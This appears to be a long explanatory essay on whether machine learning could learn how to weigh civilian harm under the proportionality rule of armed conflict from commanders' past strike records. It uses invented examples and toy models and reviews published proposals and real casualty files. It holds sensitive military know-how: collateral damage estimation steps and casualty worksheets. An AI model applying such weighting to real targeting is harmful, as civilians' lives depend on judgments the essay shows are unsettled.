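# Learning how to weigh civilian harm from past commanders' strike decisions

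## The proportionality rule and how a strike is approved

The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict bans attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Incidental harm means death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, from an attack on a military target. A separate, absolute ban covers attacks aimed at civilians. The rule sets no number for "excessive", so commanders decide for each strike, and well-staffed armed forces keep records of these decisions.

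One proposal is to have a machine learn from those files how to weigh civilian harm. This assumes that the files contain the facts the commanders weighed, that the past cases represent future ones, that the commanders' decisions were right, that a machine can recover the values behind those decisions, and that those values will remain right.

### What the rule requires

The rule's wording comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 51(5)(b) classes an attack as indiscriminate if the civilian deaths, injuries or damage expected from it are excessive when set against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and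 to choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must refrain from attacking if the harm they still expect would be excessive, and must cancel or suspend the attack if this becomes apparent only later. The United States never joined the Protocol, but Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, finds general agreement that the rule is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

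Applying the proportionality rule takes three steps. First, the planner estimates the civilian harm. According to Gillard, this includes harm that would not happen without the attack and that a reasonable person in the planner's place would foresee, even if it results from a chain of several events. For example, a strike on a power station may stop a water purification plant and spread disease. The planner gives unlikely harm less weight than likely harm.

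Next, the planner assesses the advantage, which must be military. Political gains, damage to civilian morale and speculative benefits do not count. However, the planner may consider the attack as a whole. The Allied diversion raids around Calais in 1944 made military sense only because of the landing in Normandy, and Gillard would weigh the raids and the landing together.

The third step is to judge whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. Commanders make all these judgments before the attack, as the words "expected" and "anticipated" imply, and later reviewers must judge the decision by the information reasonably available then. A strike may therefore have been unlawful even if by luck it hurt nobody, or lawful even if it killed a family whom no feasible search would have found. Commanders must use everything they know, and they cannot plead ignorance of what their staff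 could reasonably have learned.

Under the "reasonable commander" standard, proportionality depends on what a reasonably well-informed commander would have concluded from the information available before the attack. The standard owes much to the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Gillard recounts that in the case of Stanislav Galić, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. Other texts use "commander" instead of "person". The test is partly objective, so a commander who honestly reached a conclusion that no competent colleague could share would fail it.

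### Two sides without a common unit

There is no common unit for comparing civilian deaths, injuries and damage to buildings with military gains such as captured ground, destroyed launchers or a silenced command post, and the treaty does not supply one. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* reports on a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, government and academic experts who repeatedly ran into this problem. Several held that every civilian life has the same weight in every conflict, but agreed that the value of destroying a given tank depends heavily on the war and the moment. One expert noted that the units do match when a strike foils an enemy attack on civilians, because civilian lives are then on both sides of the balance. Even then, the rule does not specify how many expected civilian deaths would be excessive for a given number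 of civilian lives saved.

Gillard answers that courts compare unlike things all the time, such as privacy and national security, and that commanders constantly weigh civilian harm against military advantage. That seems right, but it shows only that people can reach a judgment, not that they would reach the same one.

The law forbids only excessive civilian harm, so two reasonable commanders may decide differently about a strike that is neither plainly acceptable nor plainly forbidden. Military manuals give examples of the clear cases. An air strike on an ammunition depot with a farmer ploughing next to it is lawful, while bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city is unlawful. For cases in between, the ICRC's commentary grants commanders "a fairly broad margin of judgment" but advises that the interests of civilians should prevail in cases of hesitation.

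A commander's weighting is how much military advantage they require for each unit of expected civilian harm. Within the band, a cautious commander with a high weighting and a bolder one with a lower weighting both comply with the rule. The rule doesn't oblige anyone to attack, so a commander may turn down a lawful strike to save ammunition, to keep a town's goodwill, or because politicians at home would object.

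### One strike, from nomination to decision

In an invented example, an enemy force repairs rocket launchers in a former bus garage at the edge of a town. A row of shops adjoins the garage, and a three-storey block of flats stands across the road. An intelligence officer nominates the garage as a target in a paper that describes the building, gives the evidence for its military use, and estimates that its loss would stop the enemy's repairs for about a month. This paper is the first document in the strike record, the stored file on a proposed attack.

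The staff now prepares a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian harm the strike will cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) describes how US forces did this. A classified edition has since replaced it, but the basic tools remain. An August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists a casualty estimation worksheet among the materials for trainee analysts.

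The 2009 method has five levels, and the analyst uses only as many as the case requires. Level 1 confirms the target's identity and checks that the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force, permit the attack. At each level the analyst uses tables of weapon effects to draw a hazard area around the target, then looks for civilian buildings or gathering places inside it. If there are none, the risk is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the analyst moves to the next level and tries a more restricted choice of weapon or method. By level 4, a bomb has to explode inside the target or below ground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments, and the aircraft has to approach on a set heading, because bombs tend to land past the target.

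Suppose that no available weapon keeps the shops and flats out of the hazard area. The analyst then reaches level 5 and estimates casualties, killed and injured together. For each building the worksheet multiplies three figures:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000 sq ft) × (people per 1,000 sq ft) × casualty factor

The density of people comes from regional tables with separate values for day, night and special events. For buildings the casualty factor is 1 if any part lies in the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half touches it. The analyst adds up the buildings and rounds up to a whole number. With invented densities, four plans for the garage come out like this:

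| Plan | Shops | Flats | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, day | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 | 6 × 2 × 0.25 = 3 | 15 |
| Large bomb, night | 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2 | 6 × 5 × 0.25 = 7.5 | 10 |
| Small bomb, day | 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 | 3 × 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 8 |
| Small bomb, night | 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 5 × 0.25 = 3.75 | 5 |

The staff chooses to drop the small bomb at night. It will wreck the machine tools, but the mechanics will be asleep elsewhere, so the safer plan gives slightly less military advantage. Gisel notes the same trade-off in real targeting. The file lists the weapon, the fuze setting, the approach heading, the day and night estimates, and the analyst's assumptions.

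The figure of five is less certain than it looks, because the method leaves out people walking or driving past and assumes that the bomb works as designed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as an expected "casualty count".

A legal adviser then checks whether the garage is a military objective, whether the staff has taken every feasible precaution, and whether a reasonable commander could find five expected casualties not excessive in relation to a month without repairs. The adviser sees no legal bar and adds a short note saying so. US staffs generally leave proportionality until this stage, after the precautions, while some European forces consider it early and return to it. Gisel's experts all agreed that it must be assessed last even if it was also assessed earlier, because each precaution can change both the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage.

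The last check before the decision is the casualty cutoff, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher level. In this operation the cutoff is three, so the local commander cannot approve the garage strike. Under the 2009 US instruction, a strike above the cutoff went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless orders had delegated the power to approve it further down. In this example, orders have delegated it to a general at corps headquarters. The general receives the file with a fuller statement of the expected advantage, and approves the strike on condition that it takes place at night with the small bomb. The record now contains a name, a time, the conditions and the word "approved". Staff may later add an assessment of what the bomb did.

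So the file holds a building-by-building estimate of the harm and a few sentences on the advantage. The general compared the two mentally, and no worksheet covers that step. Gillard points out that estimation methods do not address whether the expected harm would be excessive, which remains a value judgment for the commander.

When a target appears suddenly, the staff works through the same questions in far less time and with less information. Soldiers under fire can often do little more than aim at its source.

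### Cutoffs, legal limits and software

The cutoff is a policy that determines who can approve a strike. It is easy to mistake for the legal limit because it is the only number in the process that looks like one. If headquarters had set it at ten, the local commander could have approved the garage strike alone, but the law would have been the same. A strike may be lawful above the cutoff if the military advantage is great enough, or unlawful below it if the advantage is too small. For example, if the garage held only two broken motorcycles, five expected casualties would be hard to defend under any cutoff.

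In practice, militaries have set casualty limits separately from the proportionality rule. NATO worked to an expectation of zero civilian casualties in its 2011 air campaign over Libya and said this was stricter than the law required. Gisel also records that in coalitions, a force without a casualty cutoff has sometimes flown a mission in place of an ally whose rules would have required approval from a higher commander. The Pentagon has since told Defense Daily that it removed cutoff values from its instruction on estimating civilian harm, which did not change the proportionality rule.

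Software already does some of the staff work, such as drawing the hazard areas and doing the arithmetic. Such a program is a decision-support system, which informs or advises a human who decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself. A model trained on past strike decisions could be used in either. It would be decision support if it put a note on the general's screen saying that commanders have usually refused strikes like this one. If the same model were built into a munition that holds or releases its own fire, it would be part of an autonomous weapon, and nobody would be in a position to overrule it in the individual case.

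### Learning from labelled examples

A learning program needs features and a label for each past case. The features are the facts that describe the case, such as the type of target, the estimated casualties, the hour and the weapon. The label is the answer, here "approved" or "refused". The garage strike would be one row in a table, with "approved" in the last column.

A toy model shows what happens next. Suppose the staff scores military advantage from 0 to 10 and calls the score A, and let H stand for the estimated casualties. The model subtracts k × H from A, where k is the weighting, and converts the result into a probability of approval:

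p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − kH))

A result of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher results push it towards 1. The value of k is unknown at first, so the program starts with a guess, say 0.5. For the garage, with A = 6 and H = 5, the model gives a 97 per cent chance of approval, which fits the label. In a second file, the commander refused a strike on a radio mast beside a clinic, with A = 4 and H = 6. The model gives that strike a 73 per cent chance of approval, which is much too high.

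Training corrects such errors repeatedly. The program measures how far its probabilities are from the labels, then adjusts k to reduce the total error. With k at 1, the probability for the garage drops to 73 per cent and the one for the mast to 12, which fits the labels much better overall. Practical systems adjust thousands to billions of numbers like k and combine the features in ways that no programmer specified, but the process is much the same. Developers usually hold back some of the records and test the finished model on them to see whether it has learned a pattern or just memorised the training records.

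For a new proposal with A = 5 and H = 3, the model gives an 88 per cent chance of approval. This is a forecast of what the commanders in the files would have done. The calculation does not refer to Article 51, and it reflects the law only to the extent that the people who supplied the labels applied it.

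## Proposals to learn the weighing from past decisions

Nobody seems to have published a full design for a system that learns proportionality from real strike records. The idea comes up mostly in passing in books and articles about autonomous weapons, usually with serious reservations.

### Who has suggested it

*AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality* (Zając 2023) traces the idea to two writers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, considered in a 2009 book whether autonomous weapons could learn to imitate human proportionality judgments and extend them to new cases. Jeroen van den Boogaard, a Dutch specialist in military law, considered the same possibility in 2015.

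Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, accepts that learning from human demonstrations has been promising elsewhere in robotics, but doubts that it would work here. Citing the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, Zając notes that a learning program depends on the quality and variety of its examples. Zając thinks it "hardly certain" that military ethicists and lawyers could assemble a good enough database of properly solved cases. A limited set would be especially poor at covering the strategic and political considerations that senior commanders bring to a decision. Zając would rather people instruct a machine directly where they can.

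Zając seems to use "properly solved" to mean cases that come with the correct answer, like textbook exercises. An armed force may have thousands of strike records, but the only answer in each is the commander's decision at the time, which nobody has marked right or wrong.

Van den Boogaard's *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) concludes that autonomous weapons cannot make proportionality assessments on their own at the operational or strategic level, meaning for whole campaigns rather than single engagements. In a blog post with the same title, van den Boogaard expects that such weapons may learn from earlier operations, and that algorithms may come to reliably identify the military advantage of hitting a given target. But van den Boogaard wants humans to stay in the loop, at least for now, because the proportionality rule has many qualitative and subjective elements and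 depends heavily on time and context.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, comes closest to a working procedure. In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), she proposed that lawyers and programmers identify the applicable law, train an algorithm around the legally relevant factors, and then apply the law again to interpret its predictions. A later summary, the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), uses detention as an example. To predict whether a person poses an imperative threat to security, the team might choose features such as past hostile acts, age, links to armed groups and communications networks, then train the algorithm on past cases that include them. The team could set the system to show only high-confidence recommendations. Military lawyers would then decide whether the person meets the legal test and advise the commander. Deeks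 compares this to bail hearings, where an algorithm predicts how dangerous a defendant is and the judge still applies the law.

Deeks mentions proportionality as something militaries may want to predict, but it is a harder case than detention. Whether someone belongs to an armed group is a matter of fact that captured documents may later settle, but nothing that happens after a strike can show whether the harm expected beforehand was excessive. A proportionality model's predictions could therefore be checked only against what people decided.

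Armed forces also use software to sift intelligence and suggest targets, but there appears to be no public record of a deployed system trained to reproduce the proportionality decisions of commanders or their staff.

### Four strikes

A small invented example shows what a program could and couldn't learn from such files. Staff score each strike's military advantage, A, from 0 to 10, and estimate the number of civilian deaths it will cause, C. The commander always approves a strike if A is at least k times C, and always rejects it otherwise, where k is the commander's weighting. The program sees four decisions but does not know k.

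| Strike | A | C | Decision | What follows for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | approved | at most 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | approved | at most 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | refused | above 1.25 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | refused | above 1.8 |

The commander approved strike 2, so 6 must be at least 2k, and k can't be more than 3. The commander refused strike 4, so 9 must be less than 5k, and k must be above 1.8. Strikes 1 and 3 set looser limits, so they don't narrow the range further. The program can conclude only that k is above 1.8 and at most 3.

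Suppose the staff now nominates a target with an advantage of 5 and two expected deaths. The commander would approve the strike if k were 2.5 or less and refuse it if k were higher. The four files are consistent with either decision, so they can't settle the case, even though the commander's rule is simple and the records contain no errors.

More files would help only if some of them were close calls. A thousand more strikes like strike 1 would not narrow the range for k, but a single decision on a strike with A = 5 and C = 2 would limit it to values above or below 2.5. The program also needs refusals, because approvals alone would fit a commander with a k of zero, who gives civilian deaths no weight.

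The size of k depends on how the staff scores advantage. If they switch to a scale from 0 to 20 by doubling every score, k is above 3.6 and at most 6, and every decision stays the same. A reader therefore cannot interpret a weighting of 2.4 without knowing the scale, or compare the weightings of two headquarters that score advantage differently.

Changes that stretch the scale unevenly cause a bigger problem. Suppose another staff ranks the four targets in the same order, with strike 4 still offering the greatest advantage, but scores it 16 instead of 9 and leaves the other scores alone. The refusal of strike 4 now requires a k above 3.2, while the approval of strike 2 still requires a k of at most 3, so no value of k fits both decisions. The commander now looks inconsistent, though only the scoring has changed. This could easily happen with real files because, as Zając notes, commanders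 can almost never calculate military advantage as a number.

### Three ways to learn from the files

Designers could build quite different systems from these records.

One option is to copy the verdicts, the simplest form of imitation learning. A crude program does this by finding the past strike most similar to the new one and repeating its verdict. The new target, with A = 5 and C = 2, is one point of advantage away from strike 2 and two deaths away from strike 3, so the program approves it. The program never estimates k, and it doesn't indicate that the files leave the question open. Its answer also depends on how advantage is scaled, while the commander's own rule gives the same verdicts on any scale if k is adjusted to match. Multiplying every advantage score by three makes strike 3 the closest match, so the program rejects the target. Neural networks compare cases in much subtler ways,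 but they too can produce a verdict without containing a separate weighting that a lawyer could read and dispute.

Another option is to fit an explicit weighting, as the toy model did with the garage and the radio mast. From the four strikes, a program can report the range from 1.8 to 3 and flag the new strike as undecided. If the designer wants a single number, the midpoint of 2.4 would lead to approval. A designer who wanted to be more protective of civilians might choose 3, which would lead to refusal. Nothing in the files favors either number, so the designer would be making part of the decision. The formula itself may also be wrong, since a commander who refuses every strike next to a school, whatever the advantage, is not applying any fixed k.

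Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the recorded choices make sense. A reward function is a formula that scores outcomes by how much the decision-maker wants them. The method can use the options people rejected as well as the final yes or no. In the garage strike, for example, the staff preferred a night attack with five expected casualties to a day attack with eight. Suppose the day attack had an advantage of 6.5, because it would also have caught the mechanics, and the night attack had an advantage of 6. Choosing the night attack then implies that 6 − 5k is greater than 6.5 − 8k, so k must be above about 0.17. This is weak evidence, but a record showing only that the night attack was approved would not provide it.

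A reward function can include goals besides military advantage and civilian safety, such as saving ammunition or protecting the pilot. It can also score a plan that no commander has considered, which makes the method attractive for a system that must make its own plans. But different reward functions will often explain the same choices.

### Prototypes that use no strike records

The programs that researchers have actually built or outlined take their standard of proportionality from people who wrote it down.

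In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) reports on a project for the US Army to give robots an artificial "conscience" that limits their actions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that much of this work relied on first-order predicate logic, a formal language in which programmers can state each rule explicitly. For proportionality, Arkin drew up a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage, in which each cell marks a strike as permissible or forbidden.

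In one simulation, a drone finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The program searches weapons and release points, rules out those that would damage the hospital or the flats, and selects one that might kill the people in the taxi. The strike is permissible because the target's level of military necessity allows limited collateral damage. Arkin's team made up the values in the table for the demonstration rather than deriving them from any commander's past decisions.

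Arkin has stayed with this approach. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, uses the same convoy to illustrate a method for scoring autonomous weapons. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it meets the minimum legal standard as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean that it improves on that standard. The team plans to run each weapon through many simulated variants of a mission.

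*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, a 2026 conference paper by Maathuis, uses machine learning to classify strikes as "proportional" or "disproportional". The model describes a strike by four features: civilian injuries (low, medium or high), civilian deaths (low, medium or high), damage to civilian objects (yes or no), and military advantage (low, medium or high). This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 possible cases. In training, the program draws a case at random and labels it. It gains 10 points if the label matches an expert rule and loses 10 if it does not.

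Q-learning keeps a table with a score for each possible answer in each case, all starting at zero. After each answer, the program moves that answer's score a tenth of the way towards a target, which is the points it has just received plus a discounted estimate of the points still to come. The first correct answer therefore raises a score from 0 to about 1, and repetition widens the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers. The program's performance levelled off after about 100 of its 1,000 training episodes. It ended up getting all 54 cases right, 34 of them proportional and 20 disproportional.

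Maathuis then trained a second version that counted psychological harm as part of civilian injury. It learned more slowly but also reached 100 per cent. Because the expert rule had changed, the totals were now 32 proportional and 22 disproportional cases.

These accuracy figures show that the program can store a rule. Maathuis tested it on the same 54 cases it had trained on, and the expert rule supplied both the points and the correct answers, so the test included no unfamiliar cases. If the points had come from commanders' recorded decisions, the same program would have been copying the commanders' verdicts. It would also have needed a more detailed description of each strike, because the program gives the same answer for every strike with "high" deaths and the same three other entries, regardless of the actual number of deaths.

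Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, outline a hypothetical targeting system that combines data-driven components with ones that use written knowledge. They would make compliance with the law a design requirement from the start. A program that learns from past strikes would instead have to infer the legal standard from commanders' behaviour.

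Zając's own solution is for humans to do the weighing in advance. Before a strike on a known target, a commander would set the maximum acceptable collateral damage, and the weapon would only compare its estimate with that figure. For conventional battles, Zając suggests that commanders give each type of enemy equipment a "price tag", the amount of collateral damage they would accept to destroy it. Zając also cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argues that a nation must trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. In the example of the four strikes, people would set k directly under these proposals instead of inferring it from past decisions.

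Stating k is simpler and easier to criticise than inferring it, but it requires people to name a number they may not have. Zając concedes that it would be "a marker of insanity" to hold that saving a life justifies making seven families homeless but not eight, yet a stated k has to draw such a line somewhere. The best argument for learning from decisions is that commanders can often decide a case even when they cannot state the weighting they used, much as people can recognise a face they cannot describe.

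### The argument in five premises

Arkin's table and Maathuis's program both apply a standard that somebody has supplied. Learning from strike records makes sense only if the records already contain a standard worth applying. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The records hold the facts that the commanders weighed.
2. The recorded cases represent the cases to come.
3. The commanders' decisions were right.
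4. A machine can recover the values behind those decisions.
5. Those values will stay right.

Therefore, a machine trained on the records will weigh civilian harm correctly in future strikes.

The four-strike example assumed most of this, and changing it slightly shows what happens when an assumption is wrong. Suppose the commander refused strike 4 because it would have cut the power to a hospital, and the file doesn't mention this. The refusal is then weak evidence of how the commander weighs five expected deaths. Without the refusal, k could be as low as 1.25, but the program has no record of the commander's reason and keeps the lower limit at 1.8.

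Or suppose the files come from a desert war in which staff never expected more than five deaths from a strike, and the next war is in a city. The program can multiply k by 60, but none of the four decisions shows whether the commander would give the sixtieth death the same weight as the first.

An error by the commander would be harder to notice. Strike 2 is the only evidence that k is at most 3. If the commander should have refused it, the correct value of k might be 4 or 5, and the program would approve strikes that it ought to refuse. If the same commander had made the same mistake in the records held back from training, the program would score very well on them and the test would not reveal the problem.

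The undecided target shows that a program may fail to recover the commander's values even from complete and correct files. If it does recover them, the software's weighting stays fixed, while the law and opinions about what a reasonable commander would do can change.

The proposal assumes that the past decisions were right. Because the proportionality rule leaves room for reasonable commanders to disagree, a defender need only claim that each decision fell within the range the law allows, not that it was the only correct one. That is easier to believe, but it also reduces what the program can learn. If 2 and 3 are both lawful weightings, a program that settles on 2.4 has found one headquarters' practice within the law, but it can't learn from the files where the legal limit lies.

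How many of the premises must hold depends on what the system is for. A headquarters might want only to forecast what its commanders would usually do, so that it can catch decisions that depart from its normal practice. This requires informative records and new cases similar to the old ones, but the old decisions don't have to be right. They must be right if the same software advises a commander on what the law permits. Copying verdicts may work without recovering anyone's values, as long as the new cases closely resemble the old ones. The entire argument must hold for a weapon that decides for itself whether to fire in places and situations its designers did not foresee.

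### What a trained system would offer

One advantage of a fixed model is that it gives the same answer to the same inputs, whereas two commanders may treat the same strike differently because one is tired, has just lost soldiers, or is new to the job. If the model has learned from many commanders, some of their individual errors may also cancel out. Zając describes a related benefit. A pilot ordered not to exceed a certain level of collateral damage may lower the estimate, even unconsciously, so that the strike can go ahead. Software that compares an estimate with a limit has no motive to do so. However, a model also repeats its mistakes consistently, and a badly trained one affects strikes at every headquarters that installs it, rather than only those that a single commander reviews.

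Deeks expects predictive algorithms to make targeting and detention decisions faster and more accurate. For proportionality, the gain in speed may be small in a planned operation like the garage strike, where the staff spends most of its time gathering intelligence, choosing a weapon and estimating the harm. Speed would matter more when a target appears suddenly and nobody has time to consult a lawyer, but staff also have the least information to give the model in those cases.

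Some of the benefits that Deeks describes would come before anyone used the software. To build it, officials would have to agree on which body of law applies and which facts matter, and people outside the Defense Department could take part in that discussion. Putting numbers on features and confidence levels might also force officers to explain what drives their ordinary decisions. An explicit weighting would be more useful for this than a neural network that only copies verdicts, because lawyers could debate whether a k of 2 is too low.

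A trained system could also make past decisions easier to audit. An inspector could run last year's strikes through the model and pick out those where the commander's decision differed from the prediction. In each one, the commander may have been careless or may have noticed something important that the model did not account for, so the inspector would still have to read the file. The inspector would also miss any mistake that commanders made routinely, since the model would have learned to predict it.

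*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a chapter from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that military AI is changing the law of targeting by making its relatively indeterminate elements more mechanical and objective. A model of past decisions could change how the word "excessive" is applied in this way. If every headquarters used the same k, commanders would gradually lose the latitude the law gives them. This might protect civilians from the boldest commanders, but could also push the most cautious ones towards the average.

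Deeks warns that such systems need large amounts of high-quality data, protection against hacking and frequent retesting, and that finding the right features will take trial and error. Showing only high-confidence recommendations is a sensible precaution, but it would leave commanders without help in close cases. In the four-strike example, the system would give a recommendation for a strike like strike 1, which commanders would find easy to judge anyway, but not for the new target.

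### Prediction and judgment

A more basic objection would apply even if the data were excellent. A trained model's output, such as the toy model's 88 per cent chance of approval, measures how well a new case fits the pattern of the old ones. The proportionality rule requires someone to consider the new strike on its own terms, and nobody has yet done so when the model gives its output.

Suppose two proposed strikes each have an advantage of 6 and two expected deaths, and each would put a nearby clinic out of action. One clinic is among a dozen in a large city. The other has the only dialysis machines in the province, and its patients will die within weeks if it closes. If the casualty estimate covers only the blast, the two strikes have identical entries in the table, so the model must produce the same output for both. A commander who reads both files would see the difference, and the law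 requires the commander to take such foreseeable deaths into account.

The model may also learn patterns that have no legal significance. If staff tend to schedule their most carefully prepared strikes at night, commanders will approve night strikes more often, and the model may treat darkness itself as a reason for approval. Commanders can ask whether the hour makes any difference to the people nearby, but the model can't learn that from the correlation in the files.

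Van den Boogaard gives an example in which judging strikes one at a time goes wrong. A swarm of armed drones attacks moving targets in a city, and the harm from each attack is proportionate. But together the attacks start fires and cut off every escape route, so the total harm is excessive. A model trained on files that each describe one strike could approve every attack without ever assessing their combined harm.

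The best reply is that people also judge new cases by comparing them with old ones. The law's reasonable commander relies on training and experience, military manuals teach proportionality through stock examples such as the farmer beside the ammunition depot, and lawyers reason from precedent. If comparison with past cases disqualified a judgment, it would disqualify most human judgments too. The clinics show a fault in the table, which a designer could correct by adding a column for essential services or by using a model that reads the whole file. And if a commander makes the final decision, as Deeks proposes, the prediction is one piece of advice among several, which the commander can reject.

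This reply answers the claim that learning from past cases is worthless, but it is less convincing as a defence of letting the prediction replace the judgment. A lawyer who sets aside a precedent identifies the fact that makes the new case different and explains why it matters. A model trained only on strike decisions can give weight to a fact only if earlier decisions varied with it. If no commander in the records considered a strike on the last dialysis clinic in a province, the model has no pattern to learn from. Adding a column for that fact would not help, because it would be empty in every row.

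A large language model might well notice the dialysis machines, because it has learned about kidney disease from other sources, and could give the commander a useful warning. But the decisive part of its answer would then come from its general training, so its developers could no longer defend the answer by pointing to what experienced commanders had decided.

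## What strike records contain, and how few can be used

A program trained on strike files can learn how much a fact matters only if staff wrote the fact down and enough decisions depended on it. The proposal's first premise is that the records hold the facts the commanders weighed, but real records can fall short. An armed force may have too few. It may have thousands but be unable to pool them because they are secret or scattered. Or the records may all be in one place but lack the facts that decided the cases. More strikes would produce more files, and a change in security rules would open secret ones, but neither would recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

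### What outsiders have read

Much of what outsiders know about strike files comes from the US-led air campaign against the armed group ISIS, which carried out at least 35,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria over about eight years. In *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin built a dataset from the campaign's press releases. Dual-use objects are those that both fighters and civilians use, such as bridges and power stations. The dataset covers October 2014 to December 2018 and has 9,611 entries, which name 32,376 targets. According to one entry, three strikes near the Syrian town of Abu Kamal destroyed an ISIS wellhead and engaged two tactical units. Software picked out the target words, and the researchers sorted them by hand into one military category and fourteen dual-use ones.

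Nobody could learn to weigh civilian harm from these entries. They contain no casualty estimates, and they describe the military advantage only by naming the target. Every label would be "approved", because the entries list only strikes that took place. They give the intended target, which isn't always what the bomb hit. They never list medical facilities, schools or religious sites, although reporters on the ground found that coalition strikes had hit all three.

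Khan, who reports for the New York Times, sued the Pentagon for years under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained much richer files, more than 1,300 civilian casualty assessments covering September 2014 to January 2018. Staff opened an assessment when someone alleged that a strike had hurt civilians, and closed it with a finding of "credible" or "noncredible". Where they could match the allegation to a strike, the file often includes the intelligence behind the attack, the casualty estimate made beforehand, the steps taken to reduce harm, chat logs between the people carrying out the strike, and a description of the video.

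That is close to the strike record for the bus garage, but the files vary a great deal. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, describes the assessment of a January 2017 strike that killed at least 15 civilians in Mosul as typical of the short form used throughout the war. The assessment includes an excerpt from a survivor's interview with the LA Times. The collection is also lopsided, because every file in it concerns a strike that went ahead and then drew an allegation.

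One file does record a proportionality judgment. Later in January 2017, the coalition was watching a building in west Mosul that it believed was sleeping quarters used only by ISIS fighters, when three children appeared on the roof. Staff reassessed the target and concluded that civilians used the building too, but that it was also a weapons factory important enough to justify the possible deaths of the three children. The coalition bombed it. Reporters on the ground later established that the building was a family home.

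The mistake about the building matters little for learning, because a program inferring the commander's weighting needs the trade-off as the commander saw it, which was three children against a weapons factory. The larger problem is that the file, as Hathaway and colleagues describe it, records the advantage only as a type of building and a judgment that it was serious enough. In the notation of the four-strike example, the file implies that A was at least 3k, but without a value for A, the decision puts no limit on k. A researcher could score the advantage afterwards, but would then be supplying half of the weighing that the program was supposed to learn from the commander.

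Other files contain conflicting descriptions of the same target. In March 2017, staff classed several targets in the Syrian town of Tabqa as "exclusively" used by ISIS, although the intelligence packages for the same strikes indicated otherwise. One target was a supposed weapons factory that had been a bakery and food distribution centre, and another was a supposed police station that had been a fire station. A program learning from these files would have two descriptions of the same building and no indication of which one the commander had in mind.

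### Closed and scattered files

Armed forces classify targeting files because the files can reveal sources, weapons and habits. Scholars studying how states apply the proportionality rule therefore rarely see an ordinary decision, and courts have enforced the rule too rarely for their judgments to be a substitute. Some of the rule's reputation for vagueness may come from this secrecy rather than from its wording.

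Officials with security clearance also have trouble using strike records. According to *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, each US command kept its data on its own spreadsheets. In one case, officials could not read a damage assessment because it was on a classified network they had no access to. In another, the military had replaced the system that stored the video, and an official had to fly to another country to watch it. One officer knew "from experience that data is missing" but could not say how much.

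Strike records are harder to pool when they are split among coalition allies. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), an assessment that Congress required, found that the US military doesn't always know what civilian casualties its partners' operations cause. More than a dozen allied countries took part in the campaign against ISIS. To pool their strike files, they would have to release intelligence to one another, and the pooled files would still reflect different rules of engagement. An ally with only a few dozen files would gain the most from pooling. Without it, that ally would have to rely on a model of American decisions, which would probably also be secret because its outputs could reveal what the files contained.

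The obvious remedy is a common database. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reported that RAND's assessment recommended keeping strike data in a single program. The Pentagon's action plan of August 2022 led to work on a shared data platform. By February 2025 the Army had finished three of five trial versions, including a standard format for reporting incidents of civilian harm, and planned to put the platform into use on October 1, 2025.

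The Army then stopped paying for the data platform. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the platform did not arrive as planned, and that the Pentagon had not fully carried out any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025. The Joint Staff replied that one objective was complete. The centre that was to use the data had lost many of its staff and leaders. As of April 2026, the secretary had not announced a decision on proposals to scale back the whole effort. US law still requires a policy on civilian casualties, and the Pentagon's policy office told the inspectors that reviews were under way.

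Even a finished platform would have provided limited training data. Its designers built it around reports of civilian harm, so it would probably have held little about strikes that hurt nobody, and even less about strikes that commanders rejected.

### What the files leave out

The largest gap in strike records is military advantage, because staff calculate expected casualties but describe the advantage only in words. Results such as the number of fighters killed can't reliably fill this gap. Killing fighters is only one kind of advantage, and the legal test uses the advantage the commander anticipated, which may have little to do with what the strike achieved.

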